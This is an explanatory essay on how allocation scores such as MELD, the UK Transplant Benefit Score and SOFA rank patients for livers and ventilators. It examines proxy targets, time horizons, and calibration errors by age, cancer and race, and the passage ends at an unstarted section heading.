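# Limits of proxy metrics in algorithmic life-and-death allocation

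## How scores rank patients for organs and intensive care

An allocation score is a number that helps decide who gets a scarce treatment. Transplant agencies use such scores to rank people for donor livers, lungs and kidneys. Hospitals have also included them in their plans for epidemics, when there may be too few ventilators and intensive care beds. The inputs are usually a few blood tests, the patient's age and perhaps a diagnosis. Medical charts do not record whether an allocation will achieve goals such as saving lives or treating patients fairly, so designers choose something measurable as a proxy.

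### The shortage

About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any given time, most of them waiting for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). US surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, including 12,344 liver transplants, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit contractor to the national transplant network. Even a record year does not clear the list, because new patients keep joining it. The 2024 overview from OPTN/SRTR, the US transplant network and its statistical registry, counted 70,600 additions in 2024. The federal page *Organ donation statistics* reports that 13 people die each day while waiting.

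The British waiting list is shorter but growing. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows 8,280 active patients on 31 March 2026, up from 6,260 four years earlier, while annual transplants rose only from 4,353 to 4,602. The liver list was an exception, falling slightly from 605 to 570. By September the overall total had reached 8,700, according to LBC's *'Sharp' decline in organ donation sees service left in crisis*.

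Hospitals cannot get more livers on demand, because most come from people who have just died and few deaths leave the organs usable. Families must then usually agree, and in the UK the share who do fell from 67% in 2020/21 to 57% last year. In the US the number of deceased donors fell by 2.5% in 2025, the first drop in more than a decade. Yet about one donated organ in five goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026). Part of the shortage therefore arises after donation.

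### One liver, from listing to surgery

Scores rank only the patients whom a hospital has already accepted onto the transplant list. OpenAnesthesia's *Graft Allocation and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation* describes how US hospitals choose these patients. Liver specialists confirm the diagnosis and judge its severity, surgeons assess whether the operation is feasible, and other staff review mental health, substance use, insurance and support at home. A committee then decides. Uncontrolled cancer outside the liver rules a patient out, and individual hospitals add their own conditions. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told ABC News that a patient turned down by one hospital can sometimes get a transplant through another.

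After a patient joins the waiting list for a liver transplant, the hospital reports their blood results. These are used to calculate an urgency score, which estimates how likely the patient is to die soon without a transplant. In the US, the score for adults is called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease).

When a donor dies, a regional organ procurement organization obtains authorization and enters the donor's details into a national computer system. The software returns a ranked list of possible recipients for that organ, called an offering sequence or, in the United States, a match run. *A Revealed Preference Analysis to Develop a Composite Score That Approximates Liver* (Wood, Paquin and Tilley, 2023) analyzed 12,171 match runs from 2021 for donors aged 18 to 69. The average run ranked about 4,550 candidates. The rules sorted candidates into classes, so a very sick patient in a lower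 class could come after everyone in a higher one.

To estimate each attribute's weight, Wood and colleagues fitted a points formula to the rankings. Medical urgency counted most. An extra 1,000 nautical miles between donor and patient lowered the patient's ranking about as much as a 1.3-point drop in MELD score, and a compatible but not identical blood type lowered it about as much as a 22-point drop. Twenty-two points is most of the difference between a moderately ill patient and a dying one, though blood type match has nothing to do with how ill a patient is. These equivalences are rough, since the formula's order had a median rank correlation of 0.74 with the real one, where 1 would mean identical order.

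The procurement organization then offers the liver to the hospital of the patient at the top. The transplant team must decide quickly, and if it refuses, the offer passes to the next patient's hospital. Teams differ a great deal in what they accept, and a high place in the sequence helps a patient less at a hospital that refuses most offers. Husain cites a large kidney study that found 16-fold variation between hospitals in how quickly patients get a transplant. KSAT reports that Katherine Screws of Phoenix, who lost her small intestine in a car crash, waited three years for a new one, then received it within weeks of joining another hospital's list.

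OPTN/SRTR reports that 54.5% of adults who joined the US liver transplant waiting list in 2021 received a liver from a deceased donor within a year. In 2024, 962 patients died while on the list.

A doctor on the ward decides who gets an intensive care bed, without a national list or offering sequence. In ordinary times the rule is often first come, first served, which the American Thoracic Society has defended as "a natural lottery". This rule also spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. When beds run out, many crisis plans instead rank patients by a score, commonly SOFA, which adds up points for failing organs.

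### What a ranking can aim at

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) groups eight allocation principles under four headings: equal treatment, priority to the worst off, the greatest total benefit and social usefulness. The rows below list the principles in that order, two for each heading.

| Principle | Who comes first | Chief objection | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
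|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Anyone, by chance | Blind to large differences in what patients stand to gain | Include |
| First come, first served | Whoever has waited longest | Favors the wealthy and well connected | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Whoever has the worst prospects untreated | Blind to what the treatment would achieve | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Whoever has had the fewest years | Puts infants ahead of adolescents | Include |
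| Most lives saved | Whichever group is largest | Blind to how long people have lived or will live | Include |
| Prognosis | Whoever gains the most years | Blind to who gets the years | Include |
| Instrumental value | People who can help to save others | Open to abuse in the choice of occupations | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | People who made past sacrifices, such as organ donors | Needs intrusive inquiries | Only for irreplaceable people with serious losses |

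The principles conflict even in small cases. Suppose one liver is available and three patients could use it. The patients are invented, and their survival figures are assumed.

| | Age | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Gain | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 63 | 1 month | 6 years | 5.9 years | 9 months |
| Boris | 50 | 1.5 years | 15 years | 13.5 years | 20 months |
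| Clara | 24 | 3 years | 14 years | 11 years | 3 months |

Treating the sickest first gives the order Alma, Boris, Clara. Ranking by years of life gained gives Boris, Clara, Alma, ranking by waiting time gives Boris, Alma, Clara, and ranking the youngest first gives Clara, Boris, Alma. A lottery gives each of them one chance in three. The aim of saving the most lives doesn't help choose among them, since each patient needs one liver, unless this liver is among the roughly 10% that surgeons can split between two people. "Priority to the worst off" can mean favoring Alma, whose condition is worst today, or Clara, who will have had the least life.

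The facts about the three patients are the same in every ranking, so better data could not tell anyone which ranking to use.

Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something relevant, which other principles can supply. They call it flawed, which is worse, if it lets in something irrelevant. They argue that sickest-first is flawed because how sick Alma and Clara each happen to be this week is a morally arbitrary basis for choosing between them. Livers are always scarce, so giving one to Alma today means that somebody else goes without. Clara's disease is progressive, and she may one day be as sick as Alma is now, at a much younger age.

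Defenders of urgency reply that less sick patients may recover without a transplant or be saved later by a new treatment, while Alma cannot wait. This argument has some force for livers, since more than half of listed adults get one within a year. But ranking by urgency reduces deaths only to the extent that the people passed over can survive without a transplant; otherwise it just changes who dies. The argument therefore supports giving urgency some weight, but not ranking by urgency alone.

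Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines the principles marked "include", adds instrumental value in emergencies, and gives people aged about 15 to 40 the best chances. It excludes waiting time and sickest-first, two principles that US organ allocation relied on when they wrote. Liver allocation still depends heavily on urgency.

### Construct, target variable and proxy

Whatever the aim of an allocation system, its designers have to turn it into a number. The *construct* is what they want to know, such as how urgently a patient needs a liver or how much a transplant would help. The *target variable* is the recorded outcome that a statistical model learns to predict, such as death within 90 days. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity used in place of something important that can't be measured directly. Both the score and the target variable are proxies for the construct.

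Errors can enter at either step. The model may predict its target badly, or it may accurately predict a target that is a poor record of the construct, a problem that better statistics cannot fix. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of donor and transplant activity* counts 463 patients who died on the UK's active transplant list in 2024/25. Hospitals removed another 911 patients from the list, mostly because they had become too ill or no longer qualified. A model whose target was "died while on the list" would not count any of those 911 as deaths, though many of them probably died soon after removal.

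Biomedical facts can establish a patient's prognosis, but deciding what to do about it requires an ethical judgment. As Persad and colleagues write, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Records can show that a prediction is wrong when it gives a patient a one in five chance of dying within three months, but somebody chose the rule that this patient should therefore go first. The same prediction could support the opposite rule. In a disaster, a triage officer may pass over the patients most likely to die in order to treat those with better odds.

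### MELD on one patient

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic built MELD around 2000 to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins of the liver. The US has used it to rank liver patients since 2002. The version it adopted takes three blood tests: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears; INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per deciliter, and ln for the natural logarithm:

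MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

For a patient with bilirubin 4, INR 1.8 and creatinine 1.5, the bilirubin term is 3.78 × 1.386 = 5.24, the INR term is 11.2 × 0.588 = 6.58, and the creatinine term is 9.57 × 0.405 = 3.88. With the constant, the sum is 22.13, which rounds to 22 on a scale from 6 to 40. In the early national data, roughly a fifth of patients with scores in the twenties died within three months.

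Because the score uses logarithms, the difference in points between two test results depends on their ratio. Doubling the bilirubin adds 2.6 points whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20, and doubling the INR adds 7.8. In the original survival model, a score ten points higher corresponds to about 2.7 times the risk of death at any moment.

According to OPTN/SRTR, the network added blood sodium to the score in January 2016 and moved to MELD 3.0 in July 2023. MELD 3.0 adds albumin, a protein the liver makes, gives women 1.33 extra points and re-estimates the other coefficients. Women tend to have less muscle and so less creatinine, which had made their kidneys look healthier than they were. If the patient above has normal sodium and albumin, the MELD 3.0 score is 22 for a man and 24 for a woman. With sodium at 130 and albumin at 2.8, both somewhat low, the scores are 26 and 28. The gap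 in transplant rates between the sexes narrowed in 2023, according to OPTN/SRTR, but men still received livers at a higher rate and women still died more often while waiting.

These changes did not alter what the score predicts. With the same blood results, an otherwise healthy 30-year-old and a 69-year-old with a weak heart both score 22 under the original formula. Neither version has a term for the donor, so the score is the same whether the liver on offer is excellent or marginal. Transplant benefit is expected survival with a given organ minus expected survival without a transplant, and MELD bears only on survival without a transplant. A high score is some evidence of benefit, because it means the patient has little to lose by having the operation. But it does not measure how much the patient would gain, and Persad and colleagues note that liver transplants work less well in the sickest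 patients.

MELD can underestimate even urgency. OpenAnesthesia lists liver cancer and two lung complications among the conditions that can make a patient's case more urgent than the blood tests suggest. Such patients may receive extra points through an exception, which is a change in priority granted on request because the score doesn't accurately reflect the patient's case. The extra points are meant to correct the estimate of urgency, not to estimate benefit. The UK, by contrast, has ranked most adults for livers from brain-dead donors by predicted benefit since March 2018, when it began the national offering scheme covered in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver transplantation report*.

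These scores use old and simple statistics. MELD's developers fitted a regression to records of which patients died and when. Most allocation scores in use are regressions of this kind or plain sums of points, and a doctor can work out MELD on a pocket calculator. Even a score that uses three blood tests and no advanced AI requires someone to choose what to predict and what to do with the prediction.

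## Predicted benefit: the UK's liver transplant score

Until March 2018, the UK usually offered a donated liver first to the local transplant center, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The Transplant Benefit Score replaced the center's choice with a national ranking of patients by predicted benefit, recalculated for every donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list as the expected results. The score is much better suited to reducing waiting-list deaths than to adding years of life, because it counts only five years of survival.

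### Two survival curves

For each patient and each liver on offer, one model estimates how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and another estimates how long the patient would survive with that liver. Each model produces a curve showing the patient's chance of being alive at every point over the next five years. The area under the curve is the patient's expected survival within those five years, and the score is the difference between the two areas, in days.

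The highest possible score is about 1,826, the number of days in five years. It would go to a patient certain to die today without the liver and certain to live five years with it.

Both models are regressions fitted to registry records. The statisticians start from a baseline survival curve for a reference patient and estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of death. If a patient's characteristics multiply that risk by *r*, the patient's chance of being alive on any date is the reference patient's chance raised to the power *r*. For example, if 60% of reference patients are alive after two years, a patient at twice the risk has a 0.6², or 36%, chance of being alive then. An error in the baseline curve therefore affects every prediction made from it.

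The current rules, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), list 16 recipient characteristics and 6 donor characteristics. Recipient characteristics include age, type of disease, five blood tests, kidney support and year of registration, plus four that apply only to liver cancer. Donor characteristics include age, cause of death and diabetes.

Many accounts, including *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, instead give a total of 28 factors, which was the number in the original version. NHS Blood and Transplant's launch slides, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, gave 21 recipient factors and 7 donor factors. In a revision that took effect in October 2022, the agency kept only the factors with a statistically significant effect. It removed the recipient's sex, potassium, diabetes, waiting time and encephalopathy (confusion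 caused by liver failure), along with the donor's body mass index.

Fewer than 22 characteristics affect any one patient's score. Donor type currently has no effect, because the score covers only brain-dead donors. In May 2023 the agency set the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. At most 16 characteristics can change the score of a patient without cancer.

The score covers only part of the waiting list. Super-urgent patients come first, followed by several small groups, such as children with a rare liver tumor and people who also need a heart or lungs. If nobody in those groups takes the liver, a random draw sends it to one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of going to the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, which is ranked by score, and a 10% chance of going to a list for certain rarer conditions, which is ranked by waiting time. Scores are calculated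 to five decimal places, a precision of less than a second of predicted life, but only after the random draw has chosen the list.

For livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, transplant centers receive the offers and choose the patient themselves. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, surgeons transplanted 6,623 livers from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Of these, 2,389 went through offers to patients ranked by the score, a count that excludes the first wave of Covid-19.

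### What the five-year horizon does

The time horizon, which is the number of years over which a model counts survival, can affect who gets a liver. In an invented example with a five-year horizon, Dev, who is 30, can expect to live 3.9 of those years without a transplant and 4.6 with one. Edith, who is 63, can expect 2.4 without and 4.4 with. Dev would gain 0.7 years and Edith 2.0, so Edith gets the liver.

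Most of Dev's expected gain comes after year five. The example can be extended by assuming that each patient's risk of death stays constant at the level that gives the five-year figures, and that neither lives past 85. With a constant risk *h*, expected survival within *T* years is (1 − e^(−hT)) / h. For Dev, *h* is 0.104 a year without a transplant and 0.034 with one. For Edith, it is 0.341 and 0.052.

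| Time horizon | Dev without | Dev with | Dev's gain | Edith without | Edith with | Edith's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | Edith |
| 10 years | 6.2 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | Edith |
| 20 years | 8.4 | 14.5 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 9.5 | Edith |
| Lifetime | 10 | 25 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 10 | Dev |

Over a lifetime the ranking reverses, but Dev overtakes Edith only when the horizon reaches about 32 years. Edith's lead is larger at ten years than at five, because Dev would probably survive much of the first decade even without a transplant. The exact crossover depends on the assumptions, but extending the horizon modestly may do little for younger patients.

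A lifetime score would rest largely on extrapolation, because any 30-year record of transplant survival describes people who had surgery three decades ago. The designers chose five years because they had the data for it. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between target and construct, because the models predict five-year survival while the designers wanted to know how much life a transplant would add.

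Patient representatives raised the problem in 2015, three years before the launch. They wrote, in a response that Narayanan and colleagues quote, that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". They also pointed out that children had priority for some livers, while young adults had to compete with all other adults.

There is still a case for choosing Edith. The score compares this liver with no transplant at all, but defenders of urgency would point out that Dev may be able to wait for another one. His low score, however, makes it less likely that he gets one in time. The five-year cap would lower his score just as much if no other liver were ever going to come, so it doesn't reflect a judgment that he can wait.

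### Why the score mostly measures urgency

The score counts at most five years of survival, whether a patient is likely to live another 12 years or another 40. About 85% of recipients are alive five years after a liver transplant. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, this puts expected survival with a transplant at around 4.5 years for most groups of patients.

If survival with a transplant were the same for everyone, say 4.5 years, the score would be 4.5 minus survival without one. Ranking patients by that number gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. The second model, which was supposed to set the scheme apart from older scores, would not affect the ranking.

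The agency's own simulation had pointed this way before the launch. Using 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013, its statisticians compared existing practice with three other rules. NHS Blood and Transplant reported these results:

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
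| Longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Largest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The agency chose to rank by benefit, which produced the most patient-years. But ranking by urgency alone prevented just as many deaths and delivered 89% of the improvement in patient-years. According to the slides, the scheme could save 45 more lives a year (the difference between 93 and 48), but the same claim could have been made for ranking by urgency alone.

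Since urgency drives the ranking, the effect of age depends mainly on the model of survival without a transplant. Attia and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in a paper that seven patient groups cite in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They combined synthetic data with the records of 1,808 patients assessed by Edinburgh's transplant unit and calculated the predictions for each patient. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 by the standard urgency scores. The median MELD score was 16 in both groups.

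The medians in the benefit calculation were very different:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by 26 days in survival after a transplant and by 598 days in survival without one. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a score above 60 on UKELD, the UK's urgency scale, where 49 is the usual minimum for listing. The US and Eurotransplant systems showed no such priority by age.

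Part of the gap may be real, since a 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results. But the evidence for its size is weak. *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's liver committee, notes that the agency had recorded few deaths more than two years after listing, because by then most patients had received a transplant, left the list or died. The younger group's median of 861 days lies beyond that point. Patients who receive a transplant also tend to differ from those still waiting, so it is hard to estimate survival without a transplant from the patients who remain.

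The age effect became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. Meredith had learned of the score by accident and found no way to appeal or override it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

That claim was too strong. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, NHS Blood and Transplant said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. The figures show that young adults can reach the top of the ranking, but not how ill those 133 people had to become first, which is the subject of Attia and colleagues' comparison.

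### How cancer raised predicted survival

The age effect would remain even if the models predicted five-year survival perfectly. The problem for patients with liver cancer came from wrong predictions. If two patients were otherwise alike, the original models predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, which lowered that patient's score. Narayanan and colleagues report that patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

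The cause is probably the way the statisticians divided the data. They fitted one set of models to patients with cancer and another to everyone else, each with its own baseline curve. The reference patient without cancer had a bilirubin of 62, while the one with cancer had a bilirubin of 22, a sign of a healthier liver. People with liver cancer can qualify for a transplant because of the tumor while the rest of the liver still works fairly well. Each set of models might describe its own group adequately, but the offering sequence ranked the two groups together. The implausible result was not visible in the individual coefficients and appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both sets of models.

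A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a partial defense of the score in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it cannot explain why adding a tumor to a patient's record lengthens predicted survival without treatment.

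To fix the score, NHS Blood and Transplant tested 14 versions on 1,194 registrations from 2018/19. Cancer patients made up 21% of that group but received 12% of the actual transplants. The results depended heavily on which registration year was used for the baseline curves, an obscure technical choice. Across the versions, the share of livers offered first to a cancer patient ranged from 2% to 24%, while the number of people who died or became too ill ranged only from 42 to 52. Waiting-list deaths alone therefore gave little basis for choosing the best version.

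The working group rejected four versions for giving cancer patients too little priority and two for giving them too much, relative to their share of the waiting list. It still distrusted the baseline curves, so it replaced them with curves derived from published studies. In the version it recommended, cancer patients received 15% of first offers, up from 5% under the existing score. Simulated deaths and removals barely changed, from 49 to 48, but patient-years fell from 4,086 to 3,886. By the agency's calculation, treating cancer patients more fairly reduced total survival by about 5%. The group accepted this loss, so the revised score does not simply maximize predicted life-years.

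In the same simulation, adults under 40 received 78 transplants, compared with 91 in reality, while people aged 60 or over received 252 instead of 213. The working group noticed this shift and attributed it to the higher average age of cancer patients. Narayanan and colleagues find it unclear why the developers did not fix the age problem in either version of the score. By November 2021 at the latest, the people revising the score knew that their preferred version would shift transplants toward older patients, and they still recommended it. The agency put that version into use on 4 October 2022.

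### Results on the waiting list

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared registry data from before and after the scheme's launch. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the date of listing improved, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Attia and colleagues also note that death rates became more equal across age groups. This is a serious point in the score's favor, because a scheme that protected younger patients by letting more older patients die would need separate justification.

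Later figures are less impressive. The monitoring data in the NHS Blood and Transplant review group patients by the year in which they joined the list:

| Outcome after joining the list | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Died, or left because they had become too ill, within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died, or left because they had become too ill, within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

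These figures include patients who became too ill for surgery, so a hospital cannot improve them by taking dying patients off the list. The scheme did much better than the old one in its best years and slightly worse in its worst year. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year also varied, from 59% to 74%. Survival one year after surgery did not change significantly.

The score's effect on the early improvement is hard to separate from that of other changes. The 2018 reform also introduced national sharing of livers and offers to named patients, and Covid-19 then disrupted the service for more than a year. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and better estimates of urgency explain the gains. The agency's 2013 simulation supports their view, since ranking by urgency cut deaths exactly as much as ranking by benefit.

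Reducing deaths on the waiting list is a real achievement, but it does not show that livers go to the patients who would gain the most life from them. In these tables, a death at 30 counts the same as a death at 65, and a patient who waits three years in misery before getting a transplant counts as a success.

### The 2025 review

The agency then reviewed the whole scheme. The British Liver Trust expected a final report by summer 2025, with the agency's medical director and senior managers making the decision. In April 2025 the seven patient groups asked for more weight on years of life beyond the cap, a review of how the score treats age, and some account of quality of life. The score is built from survival curves, so it gives patients no priority for poor quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list, told the groups about being too ill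 to do anything but nap on the sofa.

Patients heard the draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the response of a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, sets out many of them. The charity has a direct interest, since doctors usually diagnose this bile duct disease in people in their twenties or thirties. According to its account, the draft called for:

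- a score based on need, with quality-of-life measures and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process
- standard exception points for certain diagnoses
- a public tool for calculating scores

Scoring patients by need would mean no longer trying to predict benefit. The 2013 simulation suggests that this would lose only about 75 patient-years out of 5,262. It would also change the choice between Dev and Edith, but it still wouldn't count Dev's extra decades. If the score ignored age and their disease were equally severe, they would rank about the same, even if Edith were in fact likely to die sooner. Quality of life could then be used to choose between them, but PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in this setting.

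In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, the agency's medical director announced that the review was complete and named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the implementation (Manas, 2025). Rowe is a co-author of the study by Attia and colleagues. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the old score as the method in use. PSC Support had already complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been implemented.

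Whoever designs the replacement will have to choose a new target, because survival over five years is a poor proxy for the years of life a transplant adds. Perfect data from every hospital would not have fixed this. Patient groups described the problem in 2015, before the score had ranked anyone and before any doctor had a reason to game it. It therefore differs from the problem described by Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once decisions or rewards depend on it.

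## Calibration: scores that misjudge groups of patients

A score is well calibrated, overall or within a group, when its predicted risks match the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated score gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death, about 30 of them will die. The first version of the UK liver score made implausible predictions for patients with liver cancer and was badly calibrated for that group.

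### Good ranking, wrong risk

A score can be badly calibrated for a group and still rank its members well. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

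In this invented example, a score sorts 1,000 patients into three levels of risk. Group A has 800 patients and group B has 200.

| Score | Predicted risk of death | Deaths overall | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Medium | 30% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 78 of 240 (32.5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| High | 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 102 of 160 (64%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

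The score overstates group B's risk at every level, but the overall predictions are exactly right because the score slightly understates risk in group A, which is four times as large. The AUROC doesn't reveal the error either, since it is about 0.75 in both groups. If a hospital short of ventilators treats only patients with a predicted risk below 25%, it turns away the 60 members of group B with medium scores, even though their real risk is 20%.

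Real scores show the same pattern. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* tested three scores on US patients and found no systematic differences between ethnic groups in how well the scores ranked patients by risk of death. But all three predicted more deaths than occurred, especially among Black and Hispanic patients.

A score can misjudge a group of patients in at least three ways. The same input, such as a blood result, may correspond to different degrees of illness in different groups. The target variable may measure the construct less accurately for one group than for another. Or the data may reflect unequal past care, so that a patient whom doctors referred late looks like one who fell ill late. These causes can overlap. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal a biased input but not a biased target, because the target is the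 standard used in the comparison.

### SOFA and the ventilator plans

SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. The total runs from 0 to 24. Its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues explain in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (2025).

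During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 30 US states wrote guidelines for rationing ventilators and other intensive care. *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly 90% of the states with a triage algorithm used some form of SOFA. New York's plan put patients with scores up to 7 first, those with 8 to 11 second and those with 12 or more last, with a lottery to break ties. Unlike a high MELD score, a high SOFA score lowers a patient's priority, because these plans aim to save the most lives. If SOFA overstates a group's risk of death, members of that group are therefore less likely to get ventilators.

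*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared scores with deaths among 95,549 patients treated at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score, but in the top tier of Pennsylvania's plan, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. The pattern was less regular in the lower tiers. In the third of the four tiers, the death rate was slightly higher for Black patients, though that difference may be due to chance.

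The researchers then raised the cutoffs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize the odds of death between Black and White patients who qualified for treatment. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets treatment, the change would have made another 15.6% of Black patients eligible under Pennsylvania's plan, 9.0% under New York's and 6.5% under Maryland's. The plans used the same score but set their cutoffs at 6, 8 and 9 points, respectively.

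*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias among 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among White patients. In a simulation of one popular plan, 9.4% of Black patients were wrongly placed below the top priority category. These patients made up about four-fifths of the Black patients in the lower categories, according to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*. A more elaborate score based on laboratory tests ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with SOFA's 0.68, but it erred in the same direction.

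A major suspected cause of the miscalibration is creatinine, which SOFA uses to score kidney function. Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with equally good kidney function, so they can receive points for kidney failure that they don't have. Miller and colleagues found that the kidney points overstated Black patients' risk, while the clotting points understated it. Removing creatinine reduced the racial miscalibration in Ashana and colleagues' data.

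Another likely cause is that SOFA ignores age. The Black patients in Miller and colleagues' study were almost eight years younger on average. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) tested the score on patients who needed life support during the pandemic. SOFA predicted that 13% of those under 40 would die, and 5% did. For those over 80, it predicted 14%, and 31% died. Leaving out age puts younger patients at a disadvantage here, as including it did in the UK liver score.

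Adding age to SOFA nearly removed the errors between age groups but did little to reduce those between racial groups. For Black patients in the hospitals used to test the new score, predicted mortality fell only from 13.6% to 13.4%, while actual mortality was 12.0%. Many states had dropped age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, so adding it to the score faces a legal obstacle.

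The plans were also weak predictors for patients in general. Jezmir and colleagues tested them on 2,272 adults with Covid-19 from STOP-COVID, a study of intensive care patients at 68 US hospitals. The AUROC was 0.61 for New York's rule, 0.64 for the raw SOFA score and 0.67 for a version of Colorado's rule, which adds points for long-term illnesses. When they used New York's rule to pick one patient out of five, they had to settle 94% of the choices by lottery because of ties. Colorado's rule led to fewer lotteries, but it ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients (AUROC 0.62 compared with 0.68). New York's rule showed no significant racial difference in accuracy, perhaps partly because it so often left the choice to chance.

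All these studies estimate what would have happened. When Ashana's team published its results in March 2021, Penn LDI reported that no hospital had yet had to activate its crisis plan.

### What SOFA-2 changes

Those studies used the old version of the score. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) kept the six organ systems and the 0-to-4 scale but revised the thresholds. SOFA-2 gives points for newer kinds of breathing support, more drugs that raise blood pressure, and treatment for delirium. The kidney score has new cutoffs and gives full points for dialysis, but it still uses creatinine. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* found that the new version tends to put patients in higher severity categories, so a state could not safely keep its old cutoffs.

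The developers tested SOFA-2 on more than 3 million intensive care admissions in nine countries. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the old score. They did not systematically check whether it worked equally well for patients of different races, ages or sexes.

Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, made that check on 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. Calibration was similar across the recorded racial and ethnic groups. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not run the old score on the same patients, so the improvement may come from the hospital rather than SOFA-2. Race was missing for 14.3% of patients, who died at nearly twice the overall rate and whose risk the score understated. The age problem clearly remains. At a score of 10, the death rate was 19.3% for patients aged 18 to 44 and 24.5% for those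 aged 75 or over.

In March 2026, a panel of the Society of Critical Care Medicine declined to recommend for or against formal triage tools, citing insufficient evidence (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026, *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults*).

### Cost as a stand-in for need

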